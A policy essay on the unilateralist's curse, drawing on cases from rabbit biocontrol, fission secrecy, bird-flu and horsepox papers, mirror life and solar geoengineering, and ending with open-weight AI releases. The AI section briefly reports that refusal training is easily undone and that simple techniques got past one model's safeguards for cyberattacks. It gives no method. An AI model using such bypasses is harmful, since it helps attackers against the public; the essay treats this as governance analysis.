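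The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998) examines why this happened. Officials had concluded that the virus would not threaten people or other species, but they refused the application because they doubted how well the virus would control rabbits and whether the applicants could manage the programme. The Commissioner considered this a departure from earlier decisions on biological controls, which had focused on the danger to other species and accepted that nobody could predict how well a control would work.

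Farmers also resented paying more for rabbit control, as the government shifted the cost from taxpayers to landholders between 1979 and 1997. Meanwhile, ministers and research funders encouraged them to expect a biological solution. Many members of normally law-abiding communities then received and spread the virus. The Commissioner judged the illegal import "highly probable" in the circumstances. In Papers Past's *Illegal introduction of virus?*, a 1985 newspaper report, the chairman of the national pest-control council had predicted that people would smuggle in another rabbit virus, myxomatosis, if the government didn't introduce it.

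This case resembles Weitzman's free driver more than the curse. Releasing the virus was cheap, the farmers expected to keep most of the benefit, and opponents who feared unknown long-term effects had to share the risk. The farmers knew the authorities had said no. More discussion of the evidence would probably not have stopped them, because officials already agreed with them about the main danger and the two sides still disagreed only about who should decide and who should pay.

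Once the virus was loose, the refusal had little effect. Officials admitted privately that they could not eradicate it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *1997*. Peden's *Rabbits killed by RHD* says the government accepted this and legalised the virus, and many regional councils later helped to spread it. Landcare Research's *Evolution of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand* describes how rabbit numbers fell sharply in many regions, then recovered in some as more animals became immune. The farmers gained some relief, but the release damaged the country's reputation for border control.

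A firmer refusal might only have delayed the virus. A later variant reached Australia and New Zealand independently, which *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* describes as a sign that confining such viruses is nearly impossible.

### When the hazard is information

In 2011 Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. The hazardous information may be data, such as the exact design of a weapon, or just the idea that something is possible. Drawing attention to a published idea can also be dangerous if it helps a malicious reader choose which of many such ideas to pursue.

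These distinctions affect how widely people can consult before they decide. The scientists with the airborne HIV could not consult widely without spreading their discovery. Describing only the general nature of a finding keeps the data secret but still reveals the idea, and a colleague who hears too little can't judge whether publication would be safe.

Consultation can help someone to act even when the hazard is already well known. Before the New Zealand decision, a government advisory group sent an information kit on the rabbit virus to every secondary school and to libraries, councils and the media. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment thought the kit had probably done little to reassure opponents, but it may have helped landowners weigh the risks for themselves and decide to break the law.

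### Szilard's request for silence

In early 1939 physicists in several countries were investigating whether a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons. If it did, those neutrons might split further atoms and start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and raised the idea of not publishing such results, which he had to justify by mentioning the possibility of a bomb.

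Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reported the neutrons in *Nature* in March. Physicists in New York had found them too, but asked an American journal to hold back their papers. British physicists offered to cooperate. The French group refused a further appeal to delay publication in April, partly because news of related American work had already reached the press. The New York physicists then released their papers, and the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split produced. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about possible uses of a chain reaction.

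Of the older cases, this one comes closest to the curse. Several groups could publish, some thought it too dangerous, and one group's refusal was enough to end the silence. But the French also wanted credit for the discovery, and they filed patents within weeks. They had good reason to think someone else would soon publish, so their decision probably brought the news forward by weeks or months at most.

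Bostrom and colleagues describe another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, who also noticed the neutrons in 1939 while working in Poland and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues say that this triggered the British bomb project, but that probably overstates his influence, since the French results were public by then and others in Britain were studying the same question. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, because he came to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

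Szilard had more success in 1940, when the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement on graphite, a material that can help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists made their own measurement, got a misleading result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the mistake slowed the German project, but a published American figure could have corrected it.

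### The hydrogen-bomb article

*The Progressive* assigned an article on the hydrogen bomb to Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had no access to secret documents and relied on public sources and interviews. In March 1979 the American government won a court order blocking publication. The order could not restrain everyone who had worked out the same information, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

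Bostrom and colleagues say four governments knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb and had each chosen not to reveal it, although five had tested one by 1979. In their account, this looks like the unilateralist's curse, with one optimist among several more cautious actors. But governments with the bomb had a selfish reason to keep others from getting it, so their silence is weak evidence that publication would harm the world. The magazine's staff also held different political values from the officials they defied. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether publishing was a mistake, and no country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article.

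### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. They believed the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September, before any outside body had decided whether he should publish them.

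The American government, which had helped to fund both teams, asked an advisory board on biosecurity to read the manuscripts. The decision then went through several stages:

- In December 2011 the board advised the teams to publish their conclusions without the methods.
- In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which in the end lasted about a year.
- In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.
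- In March the board considered revised manuscripts and new information. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

Neither team was acting alone by the time it published, because a majority of the reviewers had agreed. That majority was two thirds, which would not have met the three-quarters rule that Weitzman proposed for cooling the planet. The experiments were closer to a unilateral act, because most of this debate took place after the scientists had created the viruses. The scientists had a career interest in publishing, but nothing suggests that they doubted the public benefit.

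David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with funding from the American firm Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which hoped to develop a vaccine. Evans also thought the world should accept that such reconstruction was possible. Critics replied that smallpox vaccines already existed and that their paper would help someone who wanted to recreate smallpox.

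Two other journals reportedly turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. *PLOS ONE* had sent it to a committee on research that could be misused, and the committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The paper therefore appeared in the journal that viewed it most favourably.

### How funders and journals review such work

Concern about publication led to formal reviews well before the bird-flu dispute. Besides the journals' 2003 agreement to screen risky papers, Bostrom and colleagues cite a joint policy on misuse that three British research funders adopted in 2005. In general, a funder asks whether a proposed project could produce something dangerous, and the researchers' institution assesses the plan and supervises the work. Journal editors who are worried about a paper can consult security experts, ask for changes or reject it.

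In March 2012, while the bird-flu papers were still under discussion, the United States introduced a policy requiring agencies to screen the research they funded for specified dangers. It later extended these duties to institutions, and in May 2024 it issued a broader policy that combined its rules on misuse and on enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace that policy and to pause federal funding for some dangerous experiments.

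Reviewing a proposal protects more than reviewing a manuscript, because funders can stop a project before anyone knows the result. But researchers can use private money to bypass a public funder, and national rules differ. Authors can also submit a rejected manuscript to another journal. If they were willing to try ten journals that judged independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would accept it. Shared standards would help only if the journals also respected one another's refusals, and to do that they would have to tell one another about the paper.

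### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it, and so might the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms, HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports. They published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group included some of the people most likely to become able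 to create these organisms, and they pooled their evidence before anyone could do so.

The restraint has held so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Some scientists are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The Straits Times article proposes global rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on work aimed at mirror life, while leaving scientists free to make individual mirror molecules that could become drugs. The Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) describes a conference in Singapore on 28 September and a strategy that the research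 organisation RAND proposed in July 2026 to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life.

Holding back from creating mirror life is still easy because nobody can do it yet. Experts whom Ireland cites estimate that it would take another 10 to 30 years. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create it was growing, and that further progress could make the task cheaper and increase the number of actors who might attempt it. Some of that progress may come from useful research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells that isn't intended to lead to a mirror organism.

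The danger also remains uncertain, because no one has observed a mirror organism. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers said that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape immunity but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Publicising the danger could attract someone who wants to cause harm, but scientists had already warned about mirror life in 1992, so the 2024 call at least did not reveal a new idea. A private warning could hardly have changed what funders around the world would support.

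### Which cases fit the curse

The table compares the cases on three points. "Refusals" covers only people who are known to have held back or objected before the outcome.

| Case | Refusals | Private interest | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's rabbits | None known | Hunting | An error that most people shared |
| Rabbit virus in New Zealand | Government | Farm income | Free driver |
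| Fission results | Szilard, Rotblat and others | Credit and patents | Curse, with some self-interest |
| Hydrogen-bomb article | Governments with the bomb | A major story | Curse mixed with a conflict of values |
| Bird-flu papers | Advisory board, at first | Scientific careers | Disputed judgement, later approved by a majority |
| Horsepox paper | Two journals | Sponsor's vaccine | Curse among journals, with some self-interest |
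| Mirror life | Scientists who might have built it | Giving up a research goal | Early restraint |

None of the cases is a pure example of the curse. Self-interest was the main motive only in the New Zealand case, but private interests were present in every other case where somebody went ahead, and they usually favoured acting. A scientist who publishes, for example, gets the credit, while everyone bears the risk. Such interests could make estimates of the value of acting too high on average, which would lead to more harmful initiatives than unbiased errors would.

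The table also doesn't show whether the acts were mistakes. The rabbits did enormous damage, but nobody is known to have misused the bird-flu or horsepox papers. The lack of known misuse is only mildly reassuring, because if each of three publications had a 10% chance of eventually contributing to a disaster, there would still be a 73% chance that all three proved harmless.

### Why successful restraint is hard to see

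A scientist who recognises a danger and stays silent may leave no record, while a release leaves evidence such as newspaper reports, court files or the rabbits that spread across Australia. We know about Szilard because he wrote letters, and about many other refusals only because someone else went ahead and historians then asked who had objected. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists kept the same secret as Rotblat, but nobody can count them.

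The effect on the record could be large. Suppose groups of five actors consider 1,000 initiatives, each worth −1 in the earlier model, and every release becomes known but only one in twenty cases of successful restraint does.

| How the actors decide | Released | Restrained | Restrained and known | Releases as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | 578 | 422 | 21 | 96% |
| Carefully, with the best shared threshold | 80 | 920 | 46 | 63% |

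Careful actors would prevent 92% of the harmful releases, yet a historian would see more releases than successes in preventing them. A list of famous disasters would look much the same whether or not actors were careful, because it includes only cases in which somebody acted. Such a list can show that the curse is possible, but not how often it occurs.

The record may also over-represent successful mavericks, and it could be missing the worst disasters, because no one would be left to record a release that ended civilisation.

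A better sample would begin before anyone knew the outcome. Funders and biosafety committees keep files on proposals they turned down or changed. Researchers could count these proposals alongside the projects that went ahead, without publishing dangerous details. They could also ask scientists in confidence how often they had withheld a finding, why, and whether somebody else later published it.

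## Who should decide, and what would make the decision hold

New Zealand's farmers and officials largely agreed about the main danger of the rabbit virus, but not about who had the right to decide. Governments could also disagree about who should decide whether to cool the planet. The decision might belong to the states able to do so, to everyone who would live with the result, or to an existing body such as the United Nations. The most powerful states might also settle it between themselves.

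### A vote among those able to act

Under one of Bostrom and colleagues' norms, the actors able to undertake an initiative would vote on it and accept the majority's decision. They point out that the vote leaves out anyone who chose not to acquire the means to undertake the initiative, perhaps because it seemed dangerous. The vote may also include someone who will not abide by the result.

A vote among the states able to act can be worthless if only those in favour acquire the means to act. Suppose many states consider a harmful cooling programme, and only those that favour it build aircraft. Because of the unilateralist's curse, at least one state will probably build them. A vote among the states with aircraft would then always approve the programme, even if most states had rejected it.

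The ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically capable are not a self-selected group of this kind, because they developed their aircraft industries for other reasons. The bias would appear once some of them built a fleet and others declined. A rule that gave votes only to states with a fleet would also encourage the rest to build one.

The Antarctic Treaty has a rule like this. Its twelve original members take part in decisions, and later members gain the same right by doing substantial research on the continent. Seventeen of the 46 later members have done so. Rewarding countries for building research stations is fairly safe because the stations do little harm. The same rule for cooling would reward countries for building fleets, and each new fleet would add another state that might act alone.

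An actor who ignores the result of a vote does less damage if the actors disagree only in their judgement. With five actors and an initiative worth −1, the initiative goes ahead 3.1% of the time under a majority vote that everyone respects. If one of the five ignores the vote and follows its own opinion, the figure rises to 17.0%, compared with 57.8% without any vote. But this assumes that the disobedient actor is no keener than the others. If the keenest actor is always the one who disobeys, the vote makes no difference. This is likely with a free driver, which has the most to lose by complying.

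### A vote among those affected

Weitzman would give each country votes in proportion to its population. The table compares this with three alternatives, using rough population figures for 2025.

| Who votes | United States | China | India | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, by population | 4% | 17% | 18% | 61% |
| All UN members, one vote each | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| The ten technically capable states, one vote each | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
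| The two superpowers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the level of cooling in Weitzman's assembly takes three quarters of the votes, so any group with more than a quarter can block an increase. India and China together have about 35%, which is enough. The United States and China, the two states that Horton and colleagues expect to decide in practice, have only about 21% and could not block an increase by themselves.

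A population-weighted vote would also ignore disagreement within countries, since a government representing 1.4 billion people would cast all their votes the same way even if half of them disagreed with it. Young people, who might have to live with a termination shock, would have little say. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Poulin (2026) notes a lack of research on attitudes towards SRM in poorer countries, among young people and among Indigenous peoples. Nobody can yet predict what such an assembly would choose.

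Local groups and councils have some power over small experiments near them, but at present no comparable body could stop a government from cooling the planet. Harvard researchers abandoned a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups resisted it. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop an experiment that sprayed salt water into the air to study how to brighten clouds.

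### What the United States and China could settle

Horton and colleagues expect a large deployment to go ahead if both superpowers support it and to fail if both oppose it. If the superpowers disagree, the outcome is uncertain and the dispute could contribute to a war. This prediction about power does not contradict Weitzman's proposal, which is about what would be best for everyone. But Weitzman's assembly could not enforce its decisions against a superpower that rejected them.

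Horton and colleagues accept that their prediction conflicts with the basic principle that people deserve a meaningful voice in decisions that affect them. The countries that contributed least to climate change would have the least influence. Horton and colleagues suggest, without giving an example, that the two superpowers might bind themselves to a more inclusive institution if they were competing for other countries' support. But the superpowers could also compete by offering aid or trade to individual governments.

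Governments may already be forming their views in private. Two former government insiders say that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering solar geoengineering without admitting it publicly (Hiar 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*). States without their own experts could be at a disadvantage when negotiations begin, whether they want to prevent deployment or enable it (Centre for Future Generations 2026, *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches*).

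### The law in December 2026

No binding treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reports contributors' concern that research has no such framework either, although existing rules may cover particular places, substances or effects.

The nearest thing to a worldwide restriction is a 2010 decision by members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. It only invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the risks. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) therefore overstates the decision's force when it calls it a "de facto moratorium" and says countries may not use the technology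 on a large scale. The United States, one of the two states best able to act alone, has never joined the convention.

The decision also exempts small-scale research in a controlled setting but does not define "small-scale". The British briefing classes experiments as small if they release between one kilogram and one ton of material, and as intermediate if they release up to 1,000 tonnes. Horton and colleagues' programme would need at least a million tonnes of sulphur a year, a thousand times the intermediate limit. A state could therefore prepare extensively before anyone agreed that large-scale use had begun.

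Later meetings have done little to strengthen the decision. The Climate Action Network complained in *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* that the 2024 meeting's climate decision lacked strong language on geoengineering. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists the main results of the October 2026 meeting, from protected areas to synthetic biology, but does not include geoengineering. The next meeting is in 2028.

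In 2013, members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would control attempts to alter the climate by adding material to the ocean. Russ George had spread iron sulphate off Canada the year before. The amendment will take effect only if two thirds of the members accept it, and only a handful have. It would not cover particles that an aircraft released into the stratosphere.

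The United Nations Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither, as Lazard records. Switzerland proposed the second in 2024 to set up a group of experts, and withdrew it when governments could not agree. Many African governments wanted a commitment not to use the technology, while others objected to restrictions. The Assembly normally works by consensus, so this resembles a spoiler case, in which a few objectors can stop an initiative that needs everyone. The failure to agree left each state as free to use the technology as it was before.

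After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the country announced in 2023 that it intended to ban solar geoengineering. The company moved its launches to Nevada and California. In 2025 it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide.

Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned solar geoengineering, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. In the latest legislative session, 29 states considered 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, and only one became law. The article opposes the bans and blames many of them on the false belief that aircraft trails contain chemicals for secret purposes. Florida's law bans releasing substances into the air in the state to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. Substances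 released by aircraft elsewhere could still cool Florida along with the rest of the world.

National bans can restrain a best-shot bad only if every state with the necessary means adopts and enforces one. Britain's government says it opposes deploying the technology and has no plans to do so, but a change of government could reverse that. A proposed treaty against using it would bind its members more firmly. Some researchers oppose the treaty because they want decisions to rest on more evidence.

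### When restraint held during the Cold War

Horton and colleagues test their argument on three Cold War disputes over activities that could harm territory or resources the whole world shared.

In 1959 the twelve countries active in Antarctica agreed to set aside their disputes over territory. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and Argentina, Chile and Australia feared that the agreement would weaken their claims. They gave way after the Soviet Union tacitly accepted it and the United States publicly pressed them. The treaty banned military activity and nuclear tests while allowing research to continue. Both superpowers wanted this outcome, and neither gave up anything it already had there.

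Countries took longer to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning these tests in 1963, partly because people feared radioactive fallout. The treaty still allowed them to test underground, which was technically harder. France and China did not join. After years of protest and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand, France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980. The United States secretly helped France test underground and may have helped China.

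Fallout from different countries adds up, so the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests reduced the harm even while two countries kept testing. But one state outside an agreement could set the level of cooling for everyone. China stopped atmospheric testing 17 years after the ban. In that time, a cooling programme on the scale that Horton and colleagues describe would have cooled the planet by 0.85°C.

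The third case was an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment by putting needles into orbit in the opposite direction. The United States apparently did not believe the threat and launched its needles successfully in 1963. The Soviet Union had also proposed that other states be allowed to veto such experiments. Both sides eventually accepted a French compromise, which required states to avoid harmful contamination and consult others but gave nobody a veto. No state has ever formally used the consultation rule. Better communications satellites made the needles unnecessary.

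These cases fit Horton and colleagues' argument, but they provide only one example each of joint support, joint opposition and disagreement. They also suggest a further condition for restraint, which held where the superpowers could still get most of what they wanted in other ways. A state facing deadly heat would have no such alternative unless others helped it adapt or cut their own emissions quickly enough to matter.

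### Making the actor pay for harm

Liability would let a state act without permission but make it pay for the damage. Suppose that money can compensate for losses in the earlier five-nation example, and that a nation that cools the planet must compensate any nation left worse off than it would be with no cooling. The nation that wants 2 degrees gains 0.25 from each degree but would owe 0.75 per degree to the nation that wants none, so it would do nothing. The average loss would be 0.185, compared with 0.945 if it acted freely and 0.175 at the best level. Liability slightly overcorrects because the free driver would pay for the harm it caused but receive nothing for the benefit that the first 0.2 degrees would bring to three other nations.

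Victims would struggle to prove their case. Suppose a region has a drought in 10% of years without cooling and in 15% of years with it. Cooling then accounts for a third of the droughts, but nobody can tell which ones. A court that required each claim to be more likely true than false would reject them all. A fund could instead pay a third of the damage from every drought, if countries accepted that estimate.

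Yahav and colleagues propose a different test. States would agree on a limit to how much sunlight the particles may reflect, and a claim for damages would have to show that somebody had exceeded it. Reflected sunlight is easier to measure than the cause of a drought is to establish. But farmers ruined by a drought would have no claim under the agreement if the programme that caused it had stayed within the limit. The test therefore protects the countries doing the cooling against false claims by shifting some of the risk to the people the cooling may harm.

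Who would pay for the damage is also unsettled. Poulin asks whether funders, scientists, companies or governments should be responsible. A small company could not cover global damage, and a powerful state could ignore a judgment against it. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests, but France announced the end of its atmospheric tests before the court could decide whether they were lawful.

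A small first deployment might escape liability altogether, because the usual threshold in international law is significant harm across a border.

### Tracing particles to their source

Particles from different countries mix within weeks, so anyone measuring the stratosphere could not easily tell whose they were. Yahav and colleagues propose that manufacturers mark each batch of engineered particles with harmless trace elements or an unusual ratio of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. Anyone who collected a particle could compare its mark with public records. A second, secret signature from the factory would reveal a copied mark.

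Instruments would separately measure the amount, size and position of the particles, and scientists could use these measurements to calculate how much sunlight the particles reflected. Yahav and colleagues estimate that a million tonnes of their particles would reflect about 0.15 watts per square metre, and that about 17 million tonnes would reflect 2.5 watts. A country that secretly added 100,000 tonnes to the larger layer would increase its effect by only about 0.6%. Marked particles could reveal a deviation too small to confirm by measuring the whole layer.

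The marks would work best for detecting cheating by members of an agreement. A state outside the agreement could use unmarked sulphur, and the lack of a mark would show only that the particles did not come from a declared programme. Yahav and colleagues admit that investigators would need other evidence to identify who was responsible for a small secret release. A large programme would be easier to trace because its aircraft would be hard to hide.

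Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the law professor Matthew Waxman, advises the company. The marking scheme requires purpose-built solid particles, which Stardust is developing and sulphate programmes would not use. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company wants governments as customers. A rule requiring marked particles could therefore give it a market. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir (2026) and the same three colleagues make the case for engineered particles to a wider audience. Laboratories with no stake in the company would need to test whether the marks survive in the stratosphere and whether anyone can forge them.

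The Centre for Future Generations says independent monitoring is useful whatever a country's position on solar geoengineering. This is convincing for instruments that detect particles released by others, but less so for Stardust's scheme, because its tests would require releases into the stratosphere that opponents of the technology want to prevent. The centre's report received funding from ARIA, a British government agency that also funds cooling research, including five small outdoor experiments. Horton and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest and no specific funding for their paper.

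Identifying who acted does not stop them from acting again. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never come into force, has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea kept testing after the first was detected. In addition to measurement, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and paid for poorer members to replace those chemicals. A cooling agreement would similarly need penalties or payments large enough to change the free driver's decision.

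### Different rules for interests and judgements

When countries want different temperatures, everyone affected should have a say, including people in countries that could never build the aircraft. Restricting the vote to capable states can distort the result. If only the nations that want 1 and 2 degrees in the five-nation example could vote, Weitzman's three-quarters rule would produce 1 degree instead of 0.2, and the five nations' average loss would rise from 0.175 to 0.395. A population-weighted supermajority is a reasonable starting point, with extra protection for countries that face exceptional losses. The decision would hold only if the superpowers accepted it and the free driver had a reason to comply.

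When actors share a goal but disagree about the facts, independent evidence matters more than the number of people affected. Billions of voters can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same information. A panel that pools evidence from different sources would do more good, and its members need not represent equal numbers of people. The norms of deference are also more likely to be followed here, because an actor who wants the best for everyone has a reason to accept a more reliable judgement.

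Cooling the planet involves both kinds of disagreement, so governments could separate them. An independent panel would estimate how each level of cooling would affect each region, and an assembly of the affected countries would then vote on the level. A government that claimed to be acting for the common good could promise to stop if the panel found its programme did more harm than good. If it refused to promise this because it distrusted the panel, other governments could let it appoint some of the members. If it refused because its own people would benefit whatever happened elsewhere, they would have to offer it something in return for stopping or impose penalties severe enough to make it stop.

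## AI developers: releasing models that cannot be recalled

A company that has trained an AI model can publish it in a day, whereas cooling the planet would require new aircraft and decades of flights. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a website or a paid API. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them and run the model privately.

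### Four conditions for a unilateralist situation

One release is enough to make a capability public, whatever other developers do, so the best-shot rule applies. Suppose published models score 40, 45 and 50 on some dangerous skill. Attackers will use the one that scores 50, so a new model scoring 48 adds little, while one scoring 60 raises the level available to all of them.

Copying and running a published model is cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of one long simulated cyberattack across models. The attack cost about 85 dollars with two closed models from the American company Anthropic, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. But training such a model is expensive, so few actors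 can do it. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems.

Nobody can recall a published model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

The remaining condition, that the effect is the same whoever acts, holds only partly. A given set of weights works the same way whoever publishes it, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. But a developer can weaken a model's dangerous abilities before release, so a careful developer's release may do less harm than a careless one's. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent weakened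 its Hy4 model in this way in November 2026.

Publishing a dangerous model comes close to a unilateralist situation if the developers want what is best for everyone. In the earlier model of that situation, there was a 70% chance that at least one of seven naive actors would go ahead with a release worth −1. But developers also have commercial motives. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes various strategies for turning the popularity of open models into income. A developer that gains customers while others bear the risk of attacks resembles a free driver, and better evidence about the risk may not stop it from releasing a model.

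### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Others could build the same model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published a replica of the full model, so Leahy's decision no longer made a difference. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

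OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its fears about this model now look exaggerated. By 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of about the same size in a day for 672 dollars. The decision to wait is easier to defend than the forecast, because OpenAI could publish the model later but could not withdraw it once it was published. The delay also gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. But this experience is weak evidence about the risks of today's models, which can do far more than write plausible text.

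### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The open-weight models closest to the frontier come from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Researchers usually measure how far these models lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed equally well. The table compares several estimates, including those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Date of estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
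|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 (AISI) | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's May figure is an average for the period since January 2026. The difference in capability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Its July estimate combines a lag of 4 to 5 months on short tasks with a lag of almost 7 months on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

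The October estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the general lag could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to chips and American developers make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

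A model that is only slightly behind the frontier in time can be much less capable if the frontier is moving quickly. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on building attacks from known software flaws. It scored 32%, according to CAISI, the American institute, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

Some developers have started to delay or limit their releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and let selected security partners try the model. Ding and Anderson say that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Alibaba's reasons are less clear, since keeping the weights also protects its income.

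Z.ai announced its delay in August, before the Chinese government proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Moonshot and Alibaba released these models after the proposal, which could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. If Beijing adopts a strict rule, seven or more companies that now decide separately would face the same limit, much as home governments regulate aircraft manufacturers.

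### The case for caution

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. They expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start. Trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

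About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and no meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections in well over half of their simulated attempts, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

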